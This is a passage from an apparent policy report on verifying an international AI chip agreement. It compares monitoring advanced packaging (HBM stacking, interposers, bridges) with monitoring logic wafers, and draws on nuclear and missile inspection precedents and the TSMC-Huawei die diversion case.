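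SK Hynix chose mass reflow with moulded underfill, which it introduced with an earlier generation of HBM around 2020. A machine stacks the dies, attaching them only lightly. An oven then melts all the solder in the stack at once, and a moulding press forces liquid resin into the gaps and around the stack. The resin conducts heat better than the film, and the oven can process many stacks together. SK Hynix became the leading HBM supplier with this method, so it is proven at scale.

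In its simplest form, mass reflow needs no thermocompression bonder. An inspectorate that had listed those machines because Samsung and Micron use them could have overlooked a plant with placement machines, ovens and moulding presses, all of which are common in ordinary chip packaging. But taller stacks need thinner dies, which curl in the oven. For 12-die stacks, SK Hynix added a short burst of heat to hold each die flat as the machine places it. It uses thermocompression bonders for this step, which is shorter than the bonding step in Samsung's and Micron's process, and has been one of Hanmi's most important customers.

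The oven method also makes it harder for inspectors to estimate a plant's maximum output, because the bonder only has to tack each die in place. Suppose a bonder needs ten seconds to join a die completely but only two to tack it. With the oven method, the same machine could then handle five times as many dies. An estimate based on a complete and accurate register of the world's bonders could therefore still be far too low.

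Hybrid bonding would change the list again, because it uses no solder. It has taken longer to reach HBM than many in the industry expected. One reason is that in 2024 the standards body JEDEC agreed to let the next generation of stacks be slightly thicker, which left room for solder bumps. Another reason is yield. If each joint in a stack works with probability *p*, and the joints fail independently, a stack with *n* joints works with probability *pⁿ*. With 16 joints, 99 percent success per joint gives a stack yield of 85 percent, and 99.9 percent gives 98 percent. A commercial memory maker needs a stack yield close to 98 percent. A state in breach of an agreement could use shorter stacks instead. With eight joints at 99 percent, the yield is 92 percent, though each stack holds less memory.

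### New suppliers, new processes and ordinary equipment

Discussions of substitution often run together three situations that need different responses from an inspectorate.

A chipmaker can buy the same tool from another supplier. In 2025 SK Hynix, which had relied heavily on Hanmi for thermocompression bonders, ordered some from another South Korean company, Hanwha Semitech. An inspectorate that tracked only Hanmi's deliveries would have missed these machines. It could easily fix this by defining the tool by its capabilities, such as how accurately it places a die and how much heat and force it applies, and requiring every maker to report sales. This works less well if a state under inspection develops its own bonder and does not declare it.

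Some alternatives, such as EMIB and mass reflow, are different processes that use different tools. The inspectorate has to learn how the new process works, choose which tools to track, and find those already sold. It would at least have time to do this for a commercial process. Intel announced EMIB twelve years before the first 120-millimetre packages, and in the meantime published technical briefs and courted customers. A secret programme would not publish anything, but it could copy a process that commercial firms had already debugged. The list therefore has to cover every known process, including those that leading companies have rejected as too slow or too wasteful.

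Plants usually mount a processor by flip-chip assembly, turning the die over and soldering it directly to the substrate. Hundreds of plants have the machines for this, so tracking tools would be nearly useless if the same machines could make AI chips with HBM. Intel says EMIB uses a standard assembly flow, but that flow works only with a substrate that already contains bridges. The contacts above a bridge are also much closer together than those on the rest of the die, and manufacturers generally use accurate thermocompression bonders for contacts this fine.

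Without a bridge or interposer, the obstacle is the number of wires. Each HBM stack on a B200 has 1,024 data lines, and each line carries about 8 gigabits a second:

1,024 × 8 gigabits ÷ 8 bits per byte ≈ 1,000 gigabytes a second.

An ordinary substrate has much coarser wiring and cannot fit all those lines beneath the edge of a die. If it could fit a quarter of them, the stack would deliver about 250 gigabytes a second. The processor would also lose access to most of the memory, because the lines form 16 channels and each reaches its own part of the stack. Such a chip would work, but it would waste most of an expensive component. A designer limited to ordinary equipment might do better to leave out HBM.

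This obstacle may not last. In December 2025 JEDEC announced that it had nearly completed SPHBM4, a standard for HBM that can sit on an ordinary organic substrate. It keeps the normal DRAM dies but changes the base die beneath them, which uses a quarter as many data lines and runs each four times as fast. SPHBM4 is too new to count as a proven route. If memory makers adopt it widely, though, an accelerator could have full-speed HBM without an interposer or a bridge. The specialised work would remain with the memory maker, and the packaging plant would need little that inspectors could single out.

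Glass and panel formats are also only potential substitutes so far. A panel is a large rectangle, so it wastes less area than a round wafer when the packages are big. TSMC's panel format, CoPoS, was due to have a working pilot line in June 2026, with mass production in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Intel showed an EMIB package with a glass core in early 2026. Glass stays flatter than organic material, but it is brittle and needs its own drilling and handling tools. Either format would be a poor choice for a state that wanted to cheat soon, because the older formats already work.

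### How far Chinese firms have got

Some packaging knowledge reached China long before governments treated it as sensitive. In 2016 AMD sold 85 percent of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of the Chinese assembler Tongfu Microelectronics for about $371 million. A Chinese state investment fund provided roughly three-quarters of the money. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, found the terms of the accompanying technology licence in a Chinese regulatory filing. The licence is free, permanent and irrevocable, and would remain in force if AMD sold its remaining stake. Tongfu's joint ventures may use the technology only at those two plants, but for any customer.

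The licence covers the processes that AMD used in its own plants at the time, mainly for attaching dies to substrates, and TSMC packages AMD's MI300X accelerator, so the licence doesn't show that Tongfu can make something like CoWoS. Wilcox calls the licensed processes a foundation for advanced packaging, which seems fair, since every route in the table ends with a substrate. He found no public record that Tongfu had used AMD's technology for other customers, although Tongfu has named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, as an important customer.

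For verification, the sale of the plants may matter more than the licence, because Tongfu acquired working lines and has since run them at large scale. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint ventures in the first nine months of 2025. An agreement could restrict new machines, but Tongfu would keep the experience it has gained over a decade. American packaging rules introduced in 2025 have the same limitation, because they control shipments of chips and cannot recover technology that a company has already handed over.

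SJ Semiconductor, based in Jiangyin, is further along in packaging for AI chips, even though the United States has restricted exports to it since 2020. 中财网's *盛合晶微加码先进封装 扩产筑牢AI算力底座* (2026) reports that it makes silicon-interposer packages and stacks dies with tiny solder bumps, both in volume. Its hybrid bonding process is still in development. In October 2026 the company announced a silicon-bridge package six times the reticle size. 东方财富网's *盛合晶微：单颗封装尺寸达6倍光罩的2.5D硅桥技术完成阶段性验证* (2026) reports that the package had passed an intermediate stage of validation and was ready for customers to test, so it was not yet in volume production. China therefore has the oldest interposer route in volume production and is perhaps a few years behind on the newer ones.

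SJ Semiconductor earned 1.83 billion yuan (about $270 million) from multi-die packaging in the first half of 2026, more than half its total revenue, according to 中财网's *AI芯片放量助推封测龙头成长* (2026). That would be about 4,500 wafers a month if customers paid $10,000 a wafer, or 9,000 if they paid $5,000. Both prices are assumptions, and some of the work may not be for AI, but the company is probably at most about a tenth of TSMC's size in this business. Its output could still be significant for an agreement. At five packages a wafer, 4,500 wafers would make more than 20,000 packages a month, about twice the number of H100-class chips that satellites could reliably spot in one data centre. Most Chinese accelerators are weaker than an H100, so the difference in computing power would be somewhat smaller.

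SJ Semiconductor is also expanding. Analysts at Kaiyuan Securities (2025) cite a planned capacity of 16,000 wafers a month for multi-die packaging in Jiangyin. In 2026 the company began two further projects, with a combined investment of 19.8 billion yuan. One is a plant in Shanghai for stacked AI and data-centre chips, according to *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* (Li, 2026). *盛合晶微切入AI芯片封测核心链 2.5D产能放量在即* (中财网, 2026) reports that the Chinese AI chip designers Hygon, Moore Threads and Iluvatar bought shares in the company's public offering. This suggests that they expect to need the capacity.

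The current limit on Chinese output is less clear. Wilcox cites a Chinese securities report from March 2026 that named packaging, rather than wafer fabrication, as the main constraint on AI chips. Yet SJ Semiconductor's total revenue grew only 7 percent in the first half of the year. Its lines may have been full, or it may have lacked processor dies and HBM to package. An inspector with access to the plant could tell which by checking how many parts were waiting and how many hours the bonders ran.

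## Does a substitute route make a monitored step useless?

The argument for monitoring wafers instead of packaging is that a state can change how it joins memory to a processor but can't do without the processor die. Intel's EMIB shows that no single packaging process is indispensable. But the argument also assumes that a state could switch processes while trying to avoid detection, and that a partial check on packaging would add little to wafer monitoring.

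### Required inputs and alternative routes

Production can be drawn as a graph in which some steps are linked by "and" and others by "or". An accelerator with HBM needs a processor die *and* memory stacks *and* a way to join them. The manufacturer can join them with an interposer *or* a bridge. A route is one complete set of steps that ends in a usable chip. The table shows three simplified routes and leaves out organic interposers and the formats still in development.

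| Step | Interposer, with HBM | Bridge, with HBM | Ordinary packaging, no HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making logic wafers | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Stacking DRAM into HBM | Needed | Needed | – |
| Making interposers | Needed | – | – |
| Making substrates with bridges | – | Needed | – |
| Soldering the processor to an ordinary substrate | – | – | Needed |

A cut set is a group of steps that no route can avoid entirely. Logic wafers are a cut set on their own. Interposers are not, because two of the three routes avoid them. Monitoring bridge substrates as well would still miss the route that produces a chip without HBM, and hundreds of plants can do the soldering for that chip. If the agreement limits only chips with HBM, however, that route no longer matters, and interposers and bridge substrates together become a cut set. So whether packaging could serve as an anchor depends partly on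 how the agreement defines an AI chip.

A step that every route shares is a stronger basis for verification, because a state can't avoid it by changing route. Inspectors can also cover every route by monitoring each branch, but they then need a separate method for each process, and forgetting one process leaves a route unmonitored.

The table makes wafers look better than they are. One row covers every fab and every way of printing a circuit, while packaging is split into three. If the packaging rows were merged into one called "joining HBM to a processor", packaging would also be a step shared by every chip with HBM. If the wafer row were split by fab, it could become nearly 20 rows, by Scher and Thiergart's count. The number of rows is therefore a poor guide to which step is better to monitor. Inspectors need to know how many plants and processes each row covers, and whether they could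 recognise all of them.

A state building nuclear weapons faces the same difficulty in a model by Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*. The state can enrich uranium with any of three technologies, and an opponent chooses which tasks to delay. Without interference, the state finishes in 260 weeks. If the opponent secretly delays the best-chosen pair of tasks, it takes 356 weeks. If the state knows the plan beforehand and can change technology and reallocate its money, it still takes 348 weeks, recovering only 8 of the 96 lost weeks.

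The main reason is cascade loading, the feeding of uranium into the linked enrichment stages. All three technologies need it, but each needs its own version, so a shared step can still mean three separate jobs. Every plan the model produced covered all three versions. The eight weeks don't carry over to chips, since Brown and colleagues modelled delay rather than detection and had to assume how long each action would hold the project up.

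### A worked example

A cut set guarantees that a state will pass a monitored step, but inspectors may still miss it. Suppose, for illustration, that wafer monitoring would detect a covert programme with probability 0.8. Packaging monitoring would detect it with probability 0.6 if the programme used interposers, but only 0.1 if it used bridges. If the two kinds of monitoring succeed or fail independently, the probability that the state escapes detection is the product of their probabilities of a miss.

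| What inspectors monitor | Evasion by the interposer route | Evasion by the bridge route |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging only | 40% | 90% |
| Wafers only | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |

The substitution argument is right about a state that can use either interposers or bridges. Such a state will choose bridges, so packaging monitoring lowers its chance of success only from 20 to 18 percent. If a state can use only interposers, monitoring lowers its chance to 8 percent. Most of the value of packaging monitoring therefore depends on whether the state can switch to bridges.

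In this example, raising detection on the interposer route from 0.6 to 0.9 would achieve nothing against a state that can use bridges. Raising wafer detection from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve evasion on both routes, to 4 and 9 percent. Getting the same result on the bridge route through packaging inspections alone would mean raising detection there from 0.1 to 0.55. Even so, the 10-point gain at a fab with hundreds of customers could take more work than the 45-point gain at a handful of substrate makers.

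Nobody can supply real values for these probabilities yet. In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues use the same multiplication for nuclear programmes and call the estimate for hidden sites an unsolved task. Their simplest suggestion is to borrow the 90 percent detection rate that inspectors can reach at declared plants, but they concede that there is almost no way to validate it. Counting past cases would be better in principle, but few violations are known. A figure for a secret packaging line would be even more of a guess.

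### If both checks miss the same programme

Wafer and packaging inspections probably don't fail independently when one government controls both plants. The wafer records and the packaging records could come from the same forged list of batch numbers, and one ministry could warn both plants that inspectors are coming. How much packaging inspections add therefore depends on how often they miss a programme that wafer inspectors have already missed.

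With the individual detection probabilities unchanged, a programme could evade detection 10 to 20 percent of the time by the bridge route and 0 to 20 percent of the time by the interposer route. The rate is 20 percent if packaging inspectors catch only programmes that wafer inspectors would have caught anyway, in which case packaging inspections add nothing on either route. The rate is lowest if as many as possible of the programmes caught at packaging are ones that wafer inspectors missed. Even a 0.1 chance of detection at packaging then halves evasion by the bridge route, from 20 percent to 10.

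A weak check can be worth having if it fails for different reasons than the other checks. A fab might hide AI wafers among phone wafers by giving inspectors a false description of the design. That description would do little to hide the chips at a packaging line, where inspectors could recognize them by their memory stacks. But if the packaging inspectors only compare batch numbers with the fab's declaration, they will repeat the fab inspectors' mistake.

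Some failures inside the inspectorate will also affect both checks if the same analysts handle reports from the fab and the packaging plant. Listner and colleagues divide the inspectorate's handling of information into five stages, from planning to passing on the results, and a failure at any stage can cause it to miss a case. If each stage fails 5 percent of the time, the inspectorate misses about 23 percent of the cases it should have found.

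*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" layers for verifying how states use AI chips, including security features in the chips, sensors attached to them, interviews with staff, whistleblowers and national intelligence. Wafer counts and packaging counts are much less independent of each other than those layers are, because both count parts at plants the state controls. A whistleblower at the packaging plant would be a more independent source than a second set of records, though Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

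### What a substitute has to offer

So far the example has treated the two routes as equally useful to the state. Listner and colleagues also count what the state would gain by succeeding and lose by being caught. Leaving out false alarms, cheating pays on average if

chance of evasion × gain > chance of detection × penalty.

With wafer monitoring alone, a state expects to benefit from violating the agreement whenever the penalty is less than 25 percent of the gain. Adding packaging monitoring lowers that threshold to about 9 percent for the interposer route, but only to 22 percent for a bridge route that yields equally good chips. If the bridge route gives the state only half the gain, because the chips are slower, fewer or later, its threshold falls to 11 percent of the full gain. If it gives less than about 40 percent of the gain, the interposer route becomes the harder one to deter, and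 the substitute no longer weakens the agreement.

Capacity is the easiest requirement to meet. Suppose a covert programme wants 100,000 accelerators in a year, each with two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, and its packaging line ruins one package in five. It has to start 125,000 packages. At five packages to a wafer, it needs about 2,100 wafers a month, or 3 percent of the packaging capacity analysts thought TSMC had at the end of 2025. A modest factory would therefore be large enough to count as a substitute, unlike a laboratory line that makes a few hundred packages a year.

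Low packaging yield need not stop such a programme, but it raises the risk of detection earlier in production. At TSMC's yield of 98 percent, the programme would need parts for about 102,000 packages. At 80 percent, it would need parts for 23,000 more, or another 46,000 processor dies and 184,000 HBM stacks. The state has to divert these from plants that inspectors may be watching. Suppose the risk at the fab builds up with every diverted batch. If diverting the smaller quantity carries the example's 0.8 chance of detection, diverting the larger one carries a chance of about 0.86. The chance of evasion by the bridge route then falls from 18 percent to about 13 percent.

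Dies can be stored, so a state can build its packaging line while the fab is still diverting wafers. The line delays the programme only if it takes longer than the diversion. A wait of seven to nine months for equipment might make no difference to a patient state, but it would matter a good deal to one that had to finish before inspectors reconciled the year's accounts.

The new route may also create new signs, because someone has to make the bridge substrates and supply accurate bonders. If inspectors had a 0.3 chance of noticing the substrate order and another 0.3 chance of noticing the bonders, independent of everything else, the chance of evasion would fall from 18 percent to about 9 percent, almost as low as on the interposer route. The most dangerous substitute is therefore one that the state already runs openly for another product. It needs no suspicious purchases, so inspectors would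 have to catch the misuse of a plant they already know about.

### How nuclear inspectors treat alternative routes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has long faced the problem of substitute routes. A state that wants material for a bomb can enrich uranium or make plutonium in a reactor, and it can split the work between declared and secret plants.

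The IAEA deals with substitute routes through acquisition path analysis. Its staff work out the technically plausible paths by which a state could obtain weapon-usable material, then set an objective for detecting each step (IAEA, 2014). In one IAEA example, a state diverts uranium from a declared conversion plant, secretly shapes it into targets, irradiates them in a declared research reactor, and extracts the plutonium in a secret plant. Inspectors have four things to look for, two at declared sites and two elsewhere. Staff do not judge whether the state intends to do any of this. They do estimate how long each path would take, which *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) lists as the last of the analysis's four stages.

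The agency keeps monitoring a path even when another exists. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes software the agency now has for this work. Staff apply a coverage goal to a path, then assign performance targets for detecting its individual steps so that together they meet the goal. Strong monitoring at one step can presumably make up for weaker monitoring at another on the same path, but it can't make up for a path that avoids both steps.

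Chip inspectors could do much the same. Listner and colleagues sort the steps on a nuclear path into diversion from a declared plant, undeclared imports, misuse of a declared plant and work in a secret plant. A chip path might combine all four if a fab reported good dies as scrap, a smuggler brought in HBM, a declared packaging line ran a secret night shift, and a hidden workshop tested the packaged chips. Inspectors would set an objective for each step. Listner and colleagues also keep unattractive paths in the analysis, because a state may prefer a slow path if nobody is watching it.

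The history of nuclear inspections gives some support for monitoring more routes instead of abandoning those already monitored. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that an earlier inspection system, built around declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments responded to these failures by giving inspectors more ways to look for secret sites, and inspectors kept accounting for material at the declared ones. Baker knows of no major failure under the strongest version of the system. That is encouraging, but only a few attempts to test it are known, and the record would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

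The comparison with chips is weaker on measurement. The IAEA can work with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, but no fixed number of chips plays this role. Enrichment and plutonium plants also shed traces of nuclear material that inspectors can collect on swabs, while a hidden packaging line sheds nothing so distinctive.

### Watching the material before the weapon

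The best nuclear precedent for basing verification on wafers is the priority the IAEA gives to material over weapons. Its path analysis ends when a state has weapon-usable material and does not cover building the bomb. Its agreements also direct inspectors to concentrate on the stages where such material is made, processed, used or stored. One reason to start with the material is that it is hard to make. The US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment called producing it the first and most difficult stage of making a nuclear warhead. In this analogy, the logic wafer corresponds to the enriched uranium, and packaging to assembling the bomb in a workshop.

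The analogy has limits. Weapon-usable material has few civilian uses, so inspectors can treat any unexplained quantity as alarming, which they can't do with logic wafers. Under its agreements, the agency is also meant to minimise checks on less sensitive material. Most wafers at a fab would qualify for this lighter treatment if inspectors could tell which ones were less sensitive.

Packaging is also a bigger obstacle than the workshop comparison implies, because it requires clean rooms, accurate bonders and a supply of HBM. Even for bombs, the later steps take longer than people tend to assume. Brown and colleagues found that a hypothetical state would still need 208 weeks to complete the project if it bought enriched uranium, compared with 260 if it made its own. Buying the material saves only a year because much of the remaining work normally runs alongside enrichment.

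Stocks of dies still deserve attention. Under its older inspection rules, the IAEA aimed to detect the diversion of the most readily usable material within a month, and of material that needs much more processing within a year. Finished processor dies fall between the two. They can't train a model by themselves, but a state with HBM and an idle packaging line could turn them into accelerators in about two months.

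### Why missile inspectors watched final assembly

Missile treaties provide a precedent for monitoring packaging. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the longer-range SS-25, which had a very similar first stage and travelled in a similar canister and railcar. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American history, the United States could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of the assembly plant at Votkinsk, around the clock, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could not go inside, but they checked railcars large enough to hold a banned missile and used imaging equipment to measure the missile inside its canister. The two missiles' second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. Eight times a year, the inspectors could also have a canister opened.

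If the American inspectors had counted first stages upstream, they would still have confused the two missiles. At final assembly, they could tell the finished missiles apart without learning how the plant made them. Packaging has a similar advantage over the fab. The choice of step also depended partly on reciprocity. The treaty gave each side a site to watch, so the Soviet inspectors got a plant in Utah that makes rocket motors, which are a component rather than a finished missile.

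Gate monitoring did not have to catch every missile, because inspectors had other checks. The later START treaty also used it to count mobile missiles, and combined the count with serial numbers and notices of movements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. Inspectors at a missile base could check each missile against the records, and a missile from a secret assembly plant would have had no legitimate serial number. After gate monitoring ended at Pavlograd in Ukraine in 1995, inspectors could still make suspect-site visits there, according to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*.

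Chips are much harder than missiles to monitor at a factory gate. A missile needs a railcar, so the Votkinsk inspectors could ignore any vehicle too small to carry one. A person can carry an accelerator package out in a bag. Volume is an even bigger difference. The now-expired New START treaty replaced gate monitoring with 48 hours' notice of each missile leaving the plant, partly because Russian production had fallen from dozens of missiles a year to fewer than ten. At ten packages a wafer, TSMC's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 would produce more than 20,000 packages a day. Inspectors could not open and examine each one, so they would have to rely on automatic counts, serial numbers and random samples, and they would need access to the packaging line as well as the gate.

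## Can logic wafers carry the main burden?

Every route compared so far starts with a logic wafer, including the one that leaves out HBM. Neural networks mostly multiply large matrices, and a chip does this faster and with less electricity if its transistors are smaller and more numerous. Designers therefore want the finest process they can get. All four designers that Epoch AI tracks use TSMC's 3- or 5-nanometre processes for their leading accelerators (the "4-nanometre" process behind Blackwell belongs to the 5-nanometre family). Cerebras, an American company, makes each chip from a whole wafer and needs neither HBM nor an interposer, but TSMC still has to make the wafer.

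Few plants can make these wafers. According to the notes to MIRI's draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, most AI chips are made with the 5-nanometre family of processes, which probably only two or three plants support. The move to 3 nanometres adds more plants, but inspectors would still have only a handful to visit. Their difficulties would start inside the fab, where only about a tenth of the advanced wafers are for AI and the share of working dies varies from wafer to wafer.

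### What inspectors could count

A fab buys blank wafers from a few specialised suppliers and moves them between machines in sealed pods of up to 25. A leading-edge wafer spends about three months in production, and the factory's software logs it at every machine. Before anyone cuts the finished wafer, a tester checks each die on it. Inspectors could compare the records from all these stages.

| Record | What inspectors learn | How a state could falsify it |
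|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts | How many blank wafers entered production | Buy blanks off the books |
| Mask sets | Which designs the fab can print | Describe an AI design as something else |
| Finished wafers | How many wafers of each design came out | Report finished wafers as broken |
| Test records | How many dies on each wafer work | Mark good dies as bad |
| Scrap records | What happened to failed wafers and dies | Keep them instead of destroying them |

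A mask is a plate carrying the pattern for one layer of a chip, and a modern processor needs dozens. A fab without the right masks can't print an AI die, even if it has hidden wafers. There are also few leading-edge AI designs to check, because each is expensive. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of a design at more than $500 million for a 5-nanometre process and more than $700 million for 3 nanometres. But one mask set can print thousands of wafers, so masks don't show how many wafers a fab has printed.

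Which records inspectors need most depends on the rule they are enforcing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that this might be either a maximum number of chips or a list of authorised designs. Inspectors mainly need the masks to enforce a list, but they also need the test records to enforce a maximum. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also mentions a fallback of banning all new AI chips if monitoring their production proves infeasible. A ban would remove the need to estimate yield, since a single AI wafer would be a violation. Inspectors would still have to enter the fabs, because phone chips would remain legal. Satellite images and electricity use can confirm that a fab has shut down, but not that an open fab has stopped making AI chips.

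Baker suggests checking a fab's purchases for undeclared materials and continuously monitoring its perimeter, which could also reveal undeclared machines going in. But the perimeter is a weak place to count dies, because a large die is about the size of a postage stamp once cut, while a pod of wafers is bulky and fragile. Inspectors would do better to count dies while they are still on the wafer.

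### Recognising an AI wafer

MIRI's drafters think that monitoring AI chips would have little effect on other products, because AI chips and phone chips are "easily differentiated" even when they are made with the same process. An inspector could often tell their wafers apart too, without a microscope, because a wafer holds about 60 AI chip dies of 800 square millimetres each but about 600 phone processors of 100 square millimetres each.

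Size is not a reliable test, however. AMD's MI300X accelerator spreads its computing over eight dies of about 115 square millimetres each, close to the size of a phone processor. Nvidia's largest gaming chip, at about 750 square millimetres, would look like an AI die if judged by size. The matrix-multiplying circuits and the HBM connections along the die's edges are better evidence. But gaming and phone chips also contain smaller matrix-multiplying circuits, and a state could design an AI chip without HBM.

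The layout that inspectors would need for this may be the customer's most valuable secret. TSMC has more than 500 customers, many of them competing with each other, and most have nothing to do with AI. They would object to foreign inspectors looking through their designs. TSMC would object too, because the layouts and process records also reveal how it achieves its yields.

To limit what inspectors see, a fab could give them a digital fingerprint of every mask file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Inspectors could then pick wafers at random and put them in a sealed machine that compares each one with its registered design and reports only whether they match. Someone would still have to look at each design once to decide whether it is an AI chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral third-party authorities and privacy-preserving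 data sharing to overcome the industry's secrecy. It covers the integrity of chips rather than the number produced, but the same authority could classify designs. It also concludes that no single technique gives enough protection.

### From wafers to working dies

Epoch AI estimates the number of dies per wafer from their size, after excluding a 3-millimetre ring at the wafer's edge. A common approximation is

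dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A),

where *d* is the usable diameter (294 millimetres) and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the rim. For a die of 800 square millimetres, the result is about 62.

Suppose a fab correctly declares 10,000 finished wafers with 60 candidate dies each, or 600,000 in total. At the yields of 50 to 85 percent that Epoch AI considers typical, 300,000 to 510,000 of the dies work, enough for 150,000 to 255,000 accelerators with two dies each. Inspectors who had counted every wafer would therefore still be uncertain about 105,000 accelerators, which would fill at least ten data centres of about the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

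The wafer count sets a ceiling of 600,000 dies, but this is too loose to be much use. At the extreme, false scrap reports could hide 210,000 good dies while keeping the reported yield plausible. Calculating the ceiling also requires knowing the chip design, since the same wafers would hold about ten times as many phone-sized dies.

Inspectors who know the design can narrow the range, because larger dies have lower yields. If defects fall at random, the share of dies with none is

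yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area).

So the yield of a phone chip from the same production line gives some indication of the yield to expect from an AI chip. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when the company moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. For dies of 826 square millimetres, that yield implies about 0.11 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, the formula predicts a yield of 92 percent for Apple's A12 phone processor, which measures 83 square millimetres, and CSIS reports more than 90 percent. The match is weaker evidence for the formula if analysts used a similar one to produce the figures.

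The method does worse for SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. CSIS gives a yield of 50 to 70 percent for the phone processors of about 107 square millimetres that SMIC makes for Huawei. From that, the formula predicts a yield of 1 to 11 percent for Huawei's 666-square-millimetre Ascend 910B AI die, but CSIS's sources put the yield at about 20 percent. Real defects cluster, so they spoil fewer large dies than the formula assumes. Inspectors could use this comparison to question an implausible declaration, but not to detect a small diversion.

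The dispute over SMIC's yield also shows that inspectors need to define a "working" die. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of about 40 percent for SMIC's AI chips. CSIS's sources rejected this figure, and CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work with reduced performance. Each wafer has about 80 candidate dies, so 10,000 wafers would yield 320,000 working dies if the degraded ones count and 160,000 if they don't. Huawei had little commercial demand for the degraded dies, but a covert programme might want them, so inspectors should count them as output until they see the dies destroyed.

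Test records solve much of the problem if inspectors can trust them. The fab could falsify the records by programming its testers to fail good dies, but inspectors could catch this fairly cheaply by retesting some of the rejects. Suppose the fab reports 300,000 rejects and 15,000 of them, or 5 percent, actually work. The chance that a random sample of 60 contains at least one working die is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. Inspectors would need a tester they trust, the customer's test program and access to every reject, so the rejects would have to stay in storage until the sample is drawn. Inspectors would also need to allow for honest mistakes, because ordinary testing rejects some good dies.

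### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Since 2020, American rules had barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei. In October 2024 it emerged that the Canadian research firm TechInsights had taken apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched one TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC informed the American and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC.

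Sophgo denied any direct business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC evidence that it was not involved. Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect. TSMC said in October 2024 that it was in contact with the US Department of Commerce and had no indication that it was under investigation (heise online, *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*). In April 2025, Reuters reported that the department had been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo and that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more (Cao, 2025, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation*). TSMC has since acknowledged that it can't guarantee where its chips end up (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*).

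Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei received more than 2.9 million, and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies matching Sophgo's design. Two million dies are enough for a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use two each, or about 750,000 after the packaging losses that CSIS's sources describe.

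Outsiders at first badly underestimated the scale. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis article published the same month, referred to thousands of wafers and called the volume relatively low. But at 80 candidate dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies would take more than 36,000 wafers even if every die worked, and between 43,000 and 73,000 at Epoch AI's yields.

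TSMC didn't have this problem, since it had made and sold the wafers itself. An inspectorate with full access to its production records would have found the correct number of wafers listed under the wrong customer. The material balance would have closed, because nothing was missing from the fab.

Checking the design might have caught the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm suspected acting as a Huawei proxy*, the Sophgo chip closely resembled the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made for Huawei before the restrictions. TSMC could therefore have compared the two designs. Inspectors could also have asked why a fairly small company needed millions of large processor dies, and who would package them.

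The way the dies were found is not very reassuring either. TechInsights could examine the processor only because Huawei had put it into products, by which time most of the dies had probably left Taiwan. A year after TSMC stopped shipments, TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in several samples of the newer 910C, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). If a state kept its accelerators in a secret data centre, there would be none on the market to take apart. A wafer count would therefore need to be combined with checks on each design and on every delivery of dies, at least as far as a declared packaging plant. The United States has since tightened its own rules on who may order and package such chips.

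### SMIC's wafer bridge

Inspectors at SMIC might have struggled to decide where the fab ended. Patel and colleagues reported in October 2024 that an automated overhead track could carry wafers between two SMIC fabs. One made advanced logic, and the United States had restricted exports to it. The other officially ran only older processes and could import much more equipment. The two were legally separate but could operate as one fab.

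Patel and colleagues clearly believe that SMIC used the track, which they call a wafer bridge, to give the restricted line access to the other building's machines. Their evidence for the bridge is stronger than their evidence for how SMIC used it. Satellite images can show a connection between two roofs, but not which wafers cross it. SMIC has said in the past that it follows the laws of the countries where it does business. Inspectors could settle this by checking the log of which machines processed each wafer, if they trusted the log.

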